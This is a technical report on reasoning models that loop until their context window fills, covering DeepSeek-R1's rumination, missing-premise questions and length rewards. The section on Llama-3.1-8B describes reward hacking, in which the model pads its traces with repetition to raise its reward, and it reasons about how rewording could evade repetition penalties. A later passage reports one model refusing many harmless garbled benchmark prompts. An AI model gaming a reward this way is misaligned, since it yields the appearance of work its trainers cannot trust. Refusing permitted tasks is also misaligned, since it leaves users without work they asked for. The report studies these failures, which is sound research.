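# Overthinking in reasoning language models: repeated re-examination that uses up the context window before an answer

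## Reasoning models, context windows and the kinds of loop

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The extra steps help with hard problems in mathematics, programming and logic, but they can also lead to a failure that is now rare in ordinary chatbots. The model keeps returning to steps it has already taken, often in new words, until it fills its context window and stops without answering. Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Most published work on overthinking concerns long outputs that do reach an answer but could have reached it much sooner. This report is about the narrower and worse case in which the model never answers.

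### Generating text one token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the whole text so far becomes the input to the next step. Everything the model has already written, including repeated phrases, can therefore affect what it writes next. Generation ends when the procedure picks a special end token or the text reaches an external length limit.

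Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and the temperature controls how random the draw is. A low temperature concentrates probability on the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding.

*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening the output of reasoning models, describes that output as a reasoning process, made up of many small units, followed by a final answer. The text of the reasoning process is the reasoning trace. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places in a trace where the model goes back to reconsider something.

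### Two limits on length

The context window is the largest number of tokens, prompt and output together, that a model can handle at once. Anthropic's current Claude models have windows of 200,000 or a million tokens, and the reasoning trace counts towards that limit. OpenAI also counts the trace, which it hides from developers but bills as output. According to OpenAI's guide, a trace usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

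Whoever runs the model can also cap the output length, sometimes far below the context window. The sample code for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model with a window of 32,768 tokens, stops the output after 512. Anthropic's documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* lists different codes for an output that reached the cap and one that filled the window. OpenAI returns the same code for both. Truncation, the cutting off of an output at its token limit, therefore does not by itself show that a model used up its context window, because the limit is often a lower cap that someone set.

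OpenAI warns that a model can reach its token limit before producing any visible output, in which case the customer pays for the prompt and the reasoning but receives no answer. It suggests that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

Benchmarks also give no credit when a trace is cut off before the final answer. An automatic grader normally looks for that answer in an agreed place. For mathematics, the QwQ developers recommend a prompt that tells the model to put its final answer inside a LaTeX box. A trace that hits the limit first has no boxed final answer and scores zero, even if the right number appeared a third of the way through. This is reasonable because a long trace can contain several candidate answers, and a grader who picked out the correct one would be using the answer key, which a user doesn't have, to make a choice that the model never made.

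A hard problem may need more tokens than the cap allows, so a model whose trace was cut off may have been making steady progress rather than looping. To tell which, someone has to read the trace, or raise the cap and see whether the model reaches an answer.

### How models learn to reason at length

DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, did much to standardize how developers train reasoning models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant recipe as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example traces, followed by reinforcement learning from answers that a program can check. In the second stage, the model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at a problem. The program compares each final answer with the known solution and assigns a reward,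 and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to make successful rollouts more probable.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Yue and colleagues describe training in the style of DeepSeek-R1 as also rewarding the right output format. Neither reward distinguishes a rollout that stops at the solution from one that goes over it five more times before stopping.

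Smaller models often acquire long reasoning by distillation instead, in which a student model trains on solutions written by a stronger teacher model. The student is trained to reproduce the whole text, which includes the teacher's habits of rechecking as well as the mathematics.

### Four behaviours that look alike

Going back over a step is not a fault in itself. Suppose a model has to find how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24: 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5, and a divisor can use each prime anywhere from zero times up to its full power, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 combinations. The four traces below are invented. The first shows useful checking:

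> 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 divisors. Wait, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 already make seven. Each exponent can also be zero, so it is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The answer is 24.

Here the check caught a mistake and changed the result. Wasteful checking leaves the result as it was, but the model still answers:

> 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Let me pair them up: 1 and 360, 2 and 180, 3 and 120, and so on, twelve pairs, so 24. Once more with the formula: 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. And again, to be sure: 24. The answer is 24.

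The distinction between these two is not sharp. Pairing the divisors was reasonable because an independent method could have exposed an error, whereas running the same formula again could expose little more than an arithmetic mistake.

In a semantic loop, the same step or idea comes back in different words:

> That makes 24. But does the count include 360 itself? It does, so 24. Hmm, every number divides itself, and the formula may have skipped that case. No, taking each exponent at its maximum gives 360. Still, I should make sure the largest divisor is in there

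The token limit ends this trace, in the middle of its third pass over one doubt. No sentence occurs twice. A textual loop, by contrast, repeats the words or digits themselves:

> which gives 24 divisors, which gives 24 divisors, which gives 24 divisors, which gives 24 divisors, which

The last two traces contain the correct number but score zero. The failure is complete only when a trace never reaches an answer. A model can also go round a semantic loop a few times, then break out and answer, in which case it only wastes tokens.

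Textual loops are much easier to detect than semantic loops. A short program can find a textual loop by searching for repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or words. A semantic loop repeats ideas in different words, so a person or another model has to judge whether the meaning repeats. One kind of loop can also turn into the other, and there is some evidence that ideas start to repeat before words do.

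### Repetitive text in early language models

Textual loops are older than reasoning models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, and generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages got stuck, compared with 0.28% for text written by people. Sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities reduced the rate to 0.22%, but much of the resulting text was incoherent. They also found that each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again, which helps explain why a model rarely leaves a textual loop once it is well inside one.

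Researchers disagreed about why language models repeat themselves. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the cause was the nature of human language, since people avoid stating the obvious and the most likely next word is often the dullest. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, mainly blamed the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the next token and takes little account of how it generates a whole passage. In their model, repeated n-grams made up 43% of greedy continuations, compared with 0.5% of human ones. They proposed unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of repeats during training, and it reduced repetition substantially within 1,500 updates. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later added reinforcement learning to the method. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition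 Out*, blamed the training data instead. They found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training text and repetition in its output, and argued that the earlier remedies worked because they all in some way penalised repetition in the training text.

The decoding method alone can also keep generation from ending. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that recurrent networks, an older type of network, may generate text forever even when the model gives endless text a probability of zero. This can happen when the decoding method considers only some of the possible tokens at each step, because the end token may never be among them.

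### Two things called a repetition penalty

Papers use the term "repetition penalty" for two different interventions. A decoding penalty changes token scores during generation without changing the model's weights. *CTRL* (2019) introduced an early version, which discounts the score of any token that has already appeared. A reward penalty is a deduction from the reward during reinforcement learning, so it changes what the model learns to write.

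The two standard decoding penalties for repetition work badly on long traces, as Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*. One applies the same deduction whether a token has appeared once or a thousand times. If the deduction is small, the loop continues, and if it is large, the model can no longer use spaces and full stops. The other, the frequency penalty, grows with each use of a token, so over thousands of tokens it suppresses common words that any text needs. In one case, the model repeated a token until the penalty became too high, then picked another token and repeated that.

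Their own decoding penalty draws on file compression and penalizes repeated n-grams within a window of recent text. They report that open reasoning models using it ran under greedy decoding without degenerate repetition, whereas the standard penalties left rates of up to 4% or more. This is a real improvement on textual loops, but the method compares strings of tokens, so it does little to stop an argument from being repeated in different words. A reward penalty has the same limitation if the deduction depends on matching text.

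### Reasoning in circles

By 2025, as Ginart and colleagues note, the leading chat models had largely stopped repeating themselves, even under greedy decoding. Open reasoning models still fell into repetition. The first clear warning came in November 2024 from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, when it released the experimental model QwQ-32B-Preview. Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* page lists "Recursive Reasoning Loops" among the model's known limitations and warns of circular patterns that lead to long responses with no conclusive answer.

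The page's edit history shows that Qwen first headed the item "Endless Repetition", which suggests a textual loop, although the sentence underneath already described repetitive reasoning. The rewritten entry described a model that "circles through similar lines of thought without converging on a definitive answer", which Qwen connected with complex logical problems. This is a semantic loop, though Qwen did not use the term. The team gave no figures, so the warning shows that the developers had seen the behaviour, but not how common it was.

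A month later, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined a milder problem in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, which they call the first comprehensive study of overthinking in reasoning models. They studied models similar to OpenAI's o1, including QwQ-32B-Preview. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview reached the correct answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, producing 13 solutions in total. Some of them converted the numbers to binary or Roman numerals. The researchers had GPT-4o group the solutions by strategy, and it found only seven distinct strategies, so nearly half of the solutions repeated an earlier approach.

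Chen and colleagues found that, across three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer somewhere. This figure leaves out the problems that the model never solved, where traces that run on without a result would mostly fall. Long reasoning can still be useful. On the hardest of the three sets, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 93.0%, compared with 86.8% for a larger conventional mathematics model from the same team.

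In their survey, Hu and colleagues cite research in which reflection mostly confirmed an answer the model already had, yet training on traces that contained reflection made first attempts more accurate. Removing all the rechecking from those traces could therefore lower accuracy. They place non-termination at the verification stage, when the model has reached a correct answer, or an intermediate result it cannot reliably confirm, and keeps checking.

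The next model in the series, QwQ-32B, was released in March 2025 with a context window of 131,072 tokens. On the model's page, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 instead of greedy decoding "to avoid endless repetitions". Qwen also suggests an optional decoding penalty, but cautions that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

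## DeepSeek-R1: repeated reconsideration of solvable and unanswerable questions

Much of what researchers know about repeated reconsideration comes from DeepSeek-R1. It was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read in full, though much stronger models now exist. Two studies from April 2025 used these traces, one mainly to examine how R1 handles solvable problems and the other to examine how it handles unanswerable ones.

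### The stages of a trace

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, read R1's traces by hand and found that they follow a regular structure. The model first restates the problem and identifies what it has to find. It then splits the problem into parts and works through them to an interim answer, a stage the researchers call the bloom cycle. In the reconstruction cycles that follow, it goes back over something from the bloom cycle. The trace ends with a short final decision. The researchers then had GPT-4o label 400 traces from four kinds of task by these stages, and inspected its labels by hand.

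R1 spent about the same number of tokens defining the problem across tasks, and most of the difference in length came from the reconstruction cycles. The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to get shorter, with an occasional long one. In a long cycle, the model typically tried a new way of setting up the problem. In a short one, it either dropped a new idea halfway or returned to an idea it had already examined. Marjanović and colleagues call this return to earlier ideas rumination.

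One example is a primary-school problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much white fiber". R1 calculates a total of three bolts. It then reconsiders three times what "half that much" refers to, gets three bolts each time, and answers correctly.

In a harder example, R1 had to count the ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them must sit together. Treating the three as a block leaves six units to seat. There are 5! = 120 ways to arrange the units round the table and 3! = 6 ways to arrange the people within the block, so the answer is 720. R1 found this in its first attempt. It then tried fixing one person's seat, got 240, and went back and forth between the two methods. By the twentieth cycle it had reached a third answer, 480.

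### Two measures of rumination

To put a number on rumination, Marjanović and colleagues used the 5-gram repetition rate, which is the proportion of five-word runs in a trace that are repeats. They also measured lexical diversity:

> H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the trace, p(w) is the fraction of those words that are w, and the sum is over all the different words. A text scores 1 if every word is different and 0 if it repeats a single word. "No no yes yes" scores 0.5.

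On mathematics problems, the repetition rate rose with difficulty and lexical diversity fell. Both results suggest more rumination on harder problems, but the measures are imperfect. They compare words, so they can miss repeated ideas that are worded differently. Long texts also reuse common words and phrases, so both measures would shift somewhat in this direction simply because harder problems get longer traces. Length probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, since more time spent on reconstruction did not reliably go with more rumination across the four tasks.

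### Trace length, accuracy and token budgets

Marjanović and colleagues tested whether the extra checking in rumination made R1's answers more accurate. They used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and sampled 50 traces for each problem, which they sorted into five groups by length. For many problems, and for the test as a whole, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. With up to 6 digits R1 was always right, and with more than 12 it was almost always wrong, however long the trace.

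The researchers compared traces of the same problem, so they could rule out that long traces simply belong to harder problems, but not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. They suggest two ways a long trace can fail. The model may start down a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, in which case the wrong path causes both the length and the failure. Or it may find the right solution, wrongly reject it on checking, and settle on another answer. Some of the longest traces may also have failed because they reached the experiment's 32,000-token cap.

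R1 did not shorten its traces on request. The researchers asked it to solve AIME problems within budgets of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and to take the budget "very seriously", but it used about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget. Doubling the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 lengthened traces by about 20%, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only 5%. This is not very surprising, since R1 was trained without regard to length.

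Interrupting the trace and prompting R1 for an answer worked better. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, R1 generated 1,388 tokens on average without interruption. Interrupting it saved nearly half of those tokens with little loss of accuracy.

Most of the traces described above reach an answer, but the study also describes a few that seemed not to. In some failed programming tasks involving large codebases, R1 hit an obstacle and kept re-examining it in what looked like an endless loop.

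### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

The researchers define a missing-premise problem as one that had exactly one valid answer until someone removed a fact the answer depended on. They built four sets of these problems. For the first, they generated 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). For the second, they took 300 short arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset and shuffled the questions among them, so that a problem about cookies might end with a question about pencils. For the other two, they deleted a necessary fact from 582 GSM8K problems and from 58 competition problems in the MATH-500 dataset.

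They gave the questions to seven reasoning models and five conventional ones. GPT-4o judged whether each response abstained, meaning that it pointed out that information was missing and either asked for it or declined to answer. The table gives the average response length and abstention rate for four of the models.

| Model | Undefined formulas | Shuffled SVAMP questions | GSM8K with a fact deleted |
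|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,757 tokens, 6.0% | 1,996 tokens, 84.3% | 3,246 tokens, 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 12,911 tokens, 42.0% | 921 tokens, 88.3% | 2,302 tokens, 24.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 1,123 tokens, 78.0% | 581 tokens, 99.0% | 838 tokens, 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (conventional) | 338 tokens, 70.0% | 122 tokens, 96.3% | 202 tokens, 46.9% |

R1 used 1,226 tokens for the original GSM8K problems, so deleting a fact made its responses more than two and a half times as long. On the competition problems, the average rose from 3,200 to 7,268 tokens. GPT-4o's responses to GSM8K problems stayed at about 200 tokens with or without the deleted fact.

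Fan and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that current training leaves reasoning models without critical thinking. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstained more often than GPT-4o on all three sets in the table, and it beat all five conventional models on the GSM8K questions. Training a model to reason at length evidently doesn't have to ruin its ability to abstain, although it seems to have done so in R1.

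In 95.5% of R1's traces on the altered GSM8K questions, at least one step expressed doubt that the question could be solved, and the first such step was, on average, the second. The traces then continued with guesses about what the user might have meant. The word "alternatively" appeared about 17 times per response, compared with fewer than twice when the question was complete. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) includes similar R1 traces, in which the model tries to supply the missing information itself instead of asking the user.

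Fan and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the steps of a trace were for another reasoning model, s1.1-32B, by converting each step into a numerical representation of its content and comparing the steps in pairs. Average similarity was 0.50 for questions with a missing premise and 0.45 for complete ones. The difference is small and may partly reflect that a question with little information gives a model less to write about, but this method comes closer to detecting semantic loops than counting repeated words does.

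A small amount of distillation also passed the behaviour on to another model. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model, on just 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas, then tested it on GSM8K. The model abstained less often, and its responses to both complete and incomplete questions became longer. Its responses to incomplete questions were now longer than those to complete ones, which had not been true before. Because the researchers compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, the test can't separate the effect of the unanswerable questions from that of R1's general wordiness. Some small models distilled from R1 loop far more than R1 does.

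### Garbled problems

A solvable problem can also be hard to read. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote AIME problems in 13 reversible ways without changing the mathematics, such as by spelling each word backwards or running the text around the edge of a rectangle. A person with pen and paper could recover the original text, and for almost all of the 13 ways the prompt explained how to do so.

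On the rectangle task, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote about 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. The cap was 32,000 tokens, so many of these outputs were probably cut off. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 13,000 tokens on text that ran up and down the columns of a grid, and solved 1% of the problems. Golikov and colleagues describe such outputs as "massive, unproductive loops", but they inferred the loops from great length and low accuracy, without measuring repetition. A model that slowly copied out letters and never finished decoding them would also produce long outputs and low accuracy.

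The benchmark included a Llama model distilled from R1 but not R1 itself. The distilled model scored 0% on tasks that broke words into scattered single letters. The best closed models did much better, with GPT-5.4 losing an average of 3% over all 13 changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused many of the prompts.

A second experiment suggests one way a long trace could make later reasoning worse. Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated, ungarbled problems into one prompt and graded only the last. All the open models were less accurate on it when other problems came first. While the models worked on the last problem, their middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier ones. Attention determines how much each earlier token affects the next. Within a trace, earlier attempts at a problem might interfere with later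 ones in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

### Early guesses that conflict with the reasoning

None of this explains why a model that already has the right answer keeps checking it. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a model forms a quick guess, which they call an internal bias, as soon as it processes the question, and keeps checking when its reasoning disagrees with that guess. To observe this bias, they closed the trace before any reasoning and forced the model to answer immediately, 64 times per question. They measured how far these answers were from the one the model reached after reasoning normally.

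R1's traces were longer where the disagreement was larger. On a set of logic questions, R1 averaged 4,214 tokens on the half with more disagreement and 2,966 on the other half, a difference of 42%. On a letter-counting task, the difference was 32%. When Dang and colleagues looked more closely at two other models, the time taken to reach a first answer hardly varied with the disagreement, and the extra tokens came after that answer. This counts against the explanation that hard questions cause both bad guesses and long traces.

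On the letter-counting task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 got stuck in textual loops and gave no answer more often when disagreement was high (6.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% of the rest).

In one experiment to test for a cause, the researchers deleted the question from this distilled model's prompt as soon as the model reached a first answer. This cut the text that followed by 31% to 53%, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME rose from 36.7% to 46.7%, a gain of three problems. Dang and colleagues attribute the gains on the harder datasets largely to cases where the model had previously got stuck in a textual loop.

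In another experiment, they changed the guess itself. They fine-tuned the model on 50 statements that gave a wrong answer to a letter-counting question, then asked it that question. Its traces averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on unrelated false statements. For questions where the original guess had been far off, traces averaged 412 tokens after training on the right answer, compared with 601 after training on unrelated true statements.

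The second experiment is more convincing because the first, by deleting the question, both weakened the model's guess and stopped it from rereading the wording, which R1 kept doing in the robe problem. But the second covers only letter counting in one distilled model. Even the traces with the least disagreement contained some rechecking, so a conflicting guess is probably one of several causes.

### Correct solutions that the model ignores

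If a model keeps searching because it has not found a good enough solution, giving it one should end the search. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif tested this in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), using AIME problems and three models: two distilled from R1, and DeepScaleR-1.5B. They split each trace wherever the model wrote "wait" or "alternatively", inserted the full correct solution at each of these points as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

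The models often questioned the solution at length and sometimes discarded it for a wrong answer. One accepted the correct answer, 315, only after nearly 3,000 further tokens, and gave lack of time as a reason. The researchers saw only two cases where a model consistently accepted the solution from some point in the trace onwards. They report their results problem by problem, so it is hard to say how common rejection was overall.

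The prompt did not mark the inserted solution as correct, and a model that has learned to recheck its own interim answers will recheck this one too. The experiment therefore shows that having the right solution in the trace is not enough to make these models stop, but it does not show why. The result is compatible with an internal bias, since an inserted solution can conflict with an early guess just as the model's own reasoning can.

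### What is known about later models

Marjanović and colleagues later repeated some of their tests on two newer open models. A large Qwen3 model went through the same stages as R1, with even longer traces. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter traces without R1's reconstruction cycles, so long reasoning need not involve rumination. In both models, accuracy still rose and then fell as traces got longer.

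Missing premises remain a problem for reasoning models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models from six families with conventional versions of the same models. Performance dropped more between answerable and unanswerable questions for the reasoning versions than for the conventional ones, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. At most about a quarter of the trace was needed to identify the missing information. Because this study compares matched pairs, it is better evidence than Fan and colleagues' that reasoning training itself causes the problem.

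The training questions seem to be part of the reason. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, scored Qwen3-8B on how well it handled missing premises. Its score fell from 22.81 to 8.66 after reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone. It reached 51.73 when the training included unanswerable problems and rewarded the model for asking, giving a conditional answer or declining. A model may still be able to detect a missing premise even when it responds poorly to one. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a model's internal states still reflect the missing premise, and that ten steps of training on its own outputs were enough to correct the behaviour.

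Neither of the April 2025 teams tested DeepSeek's successors to R1, which offer more control over length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with several levels of reasoning effort, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says users of that model can trade cost for accuracy with a similar setting. R1 had no comparable setting and ignored budgets in its prompt. But a model that keeps to a lower effort level can still repeat itself or try to answer a question that has no answer.

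## Llama-3.1-8B: repetition learned in training, and what a repetition penalty misses

R1's traces come from a finished model, so they can't show how repeated checking develops. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, saw one form of it emerge during training. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on correct solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview had written to problems from the MATH dataset, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the same problems.

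### A reward that depends on length

The first experiments used a plain outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer. Traces grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token context window, and accuracy collapsed, at one point to almost zero. Traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, also outgrew the window, though their length fluctuated less.

To control this growth, Yeo and colleagues made the reward depend on length. They wanted the model to be brief when it was right and to keep trying when it was likely to be wrong. A short correct trace therefore earns more than a long correct one, while a short wrong trace loses more than a long wrong one. They call the result the cosine reward, because it moves between two values along a cosine curve:

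> R = r₁ + ½ (r₀ − r₁) (1 + cos(πL / M))

Here L is the length of the output in tokens and M is the limit, which was 14,336 in the main runs. The reward is r₀ at length zero and approaches r₁ as the output nears the limit. (The formula in their appendix has r₀ and r₁ the other way round, which contradicts their own definitions.) For correct answers they set r₀ to 2 and r₁ to 1, and for wrong answers they set r₀ to −10 and r₁ to 0. An output that reaches the limit gets −10 whatever it contains. The formula then gives these rewards:

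| Share of the limit used | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 |

At first this worked. Trace length and training accuracy were both steadier than under the plain reward.

### How repetition raised the reward

With more training, the model began to lengthen its traces on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer approaches. Yeo and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

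The table shows why training rewarded repetition. When the model can't solve a problem, stretching its trace from a quarter of the limit to three quarters raises the reward by about 7 points, whatever fills the extra space. When the model gets the problem right, the same stretch lowers the reward by only 0.7. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest when the model is often wrong. Yeo and colleagues found that the model did repeat itself more when training accuracy was low, and that they needed a stronger penalty to stop it.

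Padding raises the reward only if the trace ends before the limit, since a trace that reaches the limit loses 10 points. The cosine reward therefore encourages only loops that the model exits in time. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, describes the same padding with repeated phrases, which it attributes to another length-based reward and counters with a penalty on repeated three-word runs.

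### A penalty on the repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues added an n-gram repetition penalty to the reward. A program goes through the trace from the beginning and records every run of N tokens. Whenever a run has occurred before, the program assigns a penalty P to each token in it. A token that belongs to several repeated runs gets the penalty only once. They set N to 40 and P to −0.05, so the program penalizes only verbatim repeats of at least 40 tokens.

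Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens themselves than when subtracted from the reward at the end of the trace, presumably because the model could more easily learn which tokens had caused the deduction. A single deduction at the end would have been simpler, but the training algorithm would have spread it over every token, including any sound reasoning before the loop began.

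Even so, earlier tokens receive some of the penalty, because reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that come after it. A penalty that falls k tokens later counts for γᵏ of its full value, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, a loop of 1,000 repeated tokens lowers the reward credited to every token before it by 50 points. If γ is 0.99, the reduction is at most 5 points, and about 0.03 for a token 500 places before the loop.

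Yeo and colleagues gave the repetition penalty and the correctness reward separate discount factors and tried several combinations. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH-500, AIME 2024, TheoremQA (university-level science) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning).

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
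| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

A mild discount on the repetition penalty gave the best score on three of the four benchmarks, but the stronger discount of 0.99 gave lower scores on three of the four than no discount. The case for keeping the penalty local is therefore weaker than it seems from the argument about blame.

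With a discount factor of 0.99 on the correctness reward, the model did worse on every benchmark than it had before reinforcement learning. It abandoned approaches quickly and wrote "alternatively" more often. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the tokens shortly before the answer still received credit for it, so training no longer rewarded useful early steps.

### Training with and without the penalty

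Yeo and colleagues tested the n-gram penalty by comparing two training runs that both used the cosine reward, one with the penalty and one without. The model trained with the penalty wrote shorter traces and did better on the benchmarks. With only one run of each kind, some of the difference could be due to chance.

*AdaThink-Med* (2025) reports a much larger effect in the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, after training it on medical questions with a method that adapts output length. Without an n-gram penalty, the model fell into textual loops that ran to the 1,024-token cap, and its average accuracy was 13.26%. With the penalty, accuracy was 55.59% and outputs averaged 64 tokens. Qwen2.5 models trained the same way did not need the penalty, so the tendency to loop depends partly on the base model.

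### The usual formulas

A common version of the reward penalty gives the whole trace one deduction, based on the share of its n-grams that are repeats:

> deduction = λ × (1 − U / T)

T is the total number of n-grams in the trace, U is the number of distinct n-grams, and λ sets the size of the deduction. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026), which describes an agent for image and text forensics, sets n to 3 and λ to 1. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the deduction only above a threshold, to allow for the phrases that any long text reuses. Liquid AI also used an n-gram penalty in training its small model LFM2.5.

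If s(a) is the model's score for a candidate token a, the two standard decoding penalties change it to:

> fixed penalty: s(a) − β, if a has already appeared
>
> frequency penalty: s(a) − α × c(a), where c(a) is the number of times a has appeared

In one failure that Ginart and colleagues describe, α was 0.3. At that setting, a full stop loses 30 points after 100 uses, which rules it out almost completely.

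### One result checked three times

Suppose a model has worked out that (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab and wants to be sure. The two passages below are invented. In the first, the model repeats one check word for word:

> The factors are 2a and 2b, so 4ab is right.

In the other, it checks the result by algebra, then by substituting a = 3 and b = 2, then in the special case where b is zero:

> The factors are 2a and 2b, so 4ab is right. If a is 3 and b is 2, 25 minus 1 is 24, so 4ab is right. If b is zero, the squares match, so 4ab is right.

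Here each word or number counts as one token, punctuation is ignored, and n is 3. The verbatim passage has 30 words and therefore 28 three-word runs, but only 10 are distinct, because the runs within the first sentence and across the first sentence break repeat through the rest of the passage. The passage with varied checks has 34 words and 32 runs, of which 28 are distinct.

| | Runs in total | Different runs | Share repeated |
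|---|---|---|---|
| Same check three times | 28 | 10 | 1 − 10/28 = 0.64 |
| Three different checks | 32 | 28 | 1 − 28/32 = 0.125 |

With λ at 1, the verbatim passage loses 0.64 points and the varied one loses 0.125. The varied passage's deduction comes entirely from the closing words "so 4ab is right", and if the model also varied its conclusions, it would lose nothing. Both passages confirm the same result three times after the algebra had already proved it.

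Yeo and colleagues' settings would penalize neither passage, since both are shorter than 40 tokens. If the model kept repeating the ten-word sentence, the penalty would start at the fiftieth word, where the first repeated run of 40 ends. A model that kept finding new viewpoints, or rewording old ones, could continue to the token limit without any penalty.

The standard decoding penalties can't tell the two passages apart either, because they count single tokens. "4ab" appears three times in each passage, so the frequency penalty lowers its score by the same amount in both.

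### Whether models learn to escape the penalty

A model under an n-gram penalty can reduce the deduction by stopping sooner or by changing its wording. When the penalty is combined with the cosine reward, changing the wording yields a higher reward on problems the model can't solve, because it keeps the benefit of a long trace. This creates an incentive to replace textual loops with semantic ones, which repeat the same ideas in different words.

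There seems to be no published first-hand report of a model responding to a repetition penalty in this way. The escape follows from how the detectors work, and nobody has shown that models learn it as a strategy. A model could also produce semantic loops for reasons unrelated to the penalty, as R1 apparently does.

Two results from Yeo and colleagues bear on what a repetition penalty misses, but neither is conclusive. In one run, they made the reward for a correct answer rise with length, from 0 to 10, and kept the n-gram penalty. Traces still grew explosively, and the model became worse at stopping within the context window, but Yeo and colleagues don't describe what filled the long traces.

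The other result is a short extract from a model trained with the penalty and a strong discount on correctness. The model tries to solve p(p(x)) = x, where p is a quadratic. It considers whether the solutions are something other than the fixed points of p, then whether p has an inverse, and then proposes to find the roots of p(p(x)) − x = 0, which is the equation it started with. The model thus returns to the same idea in new words despite the penalty on textual repetition. However, Yeo and colleagues attribute the jumping between approaches to the discount, and a single extract can't show what the penalty contributed.

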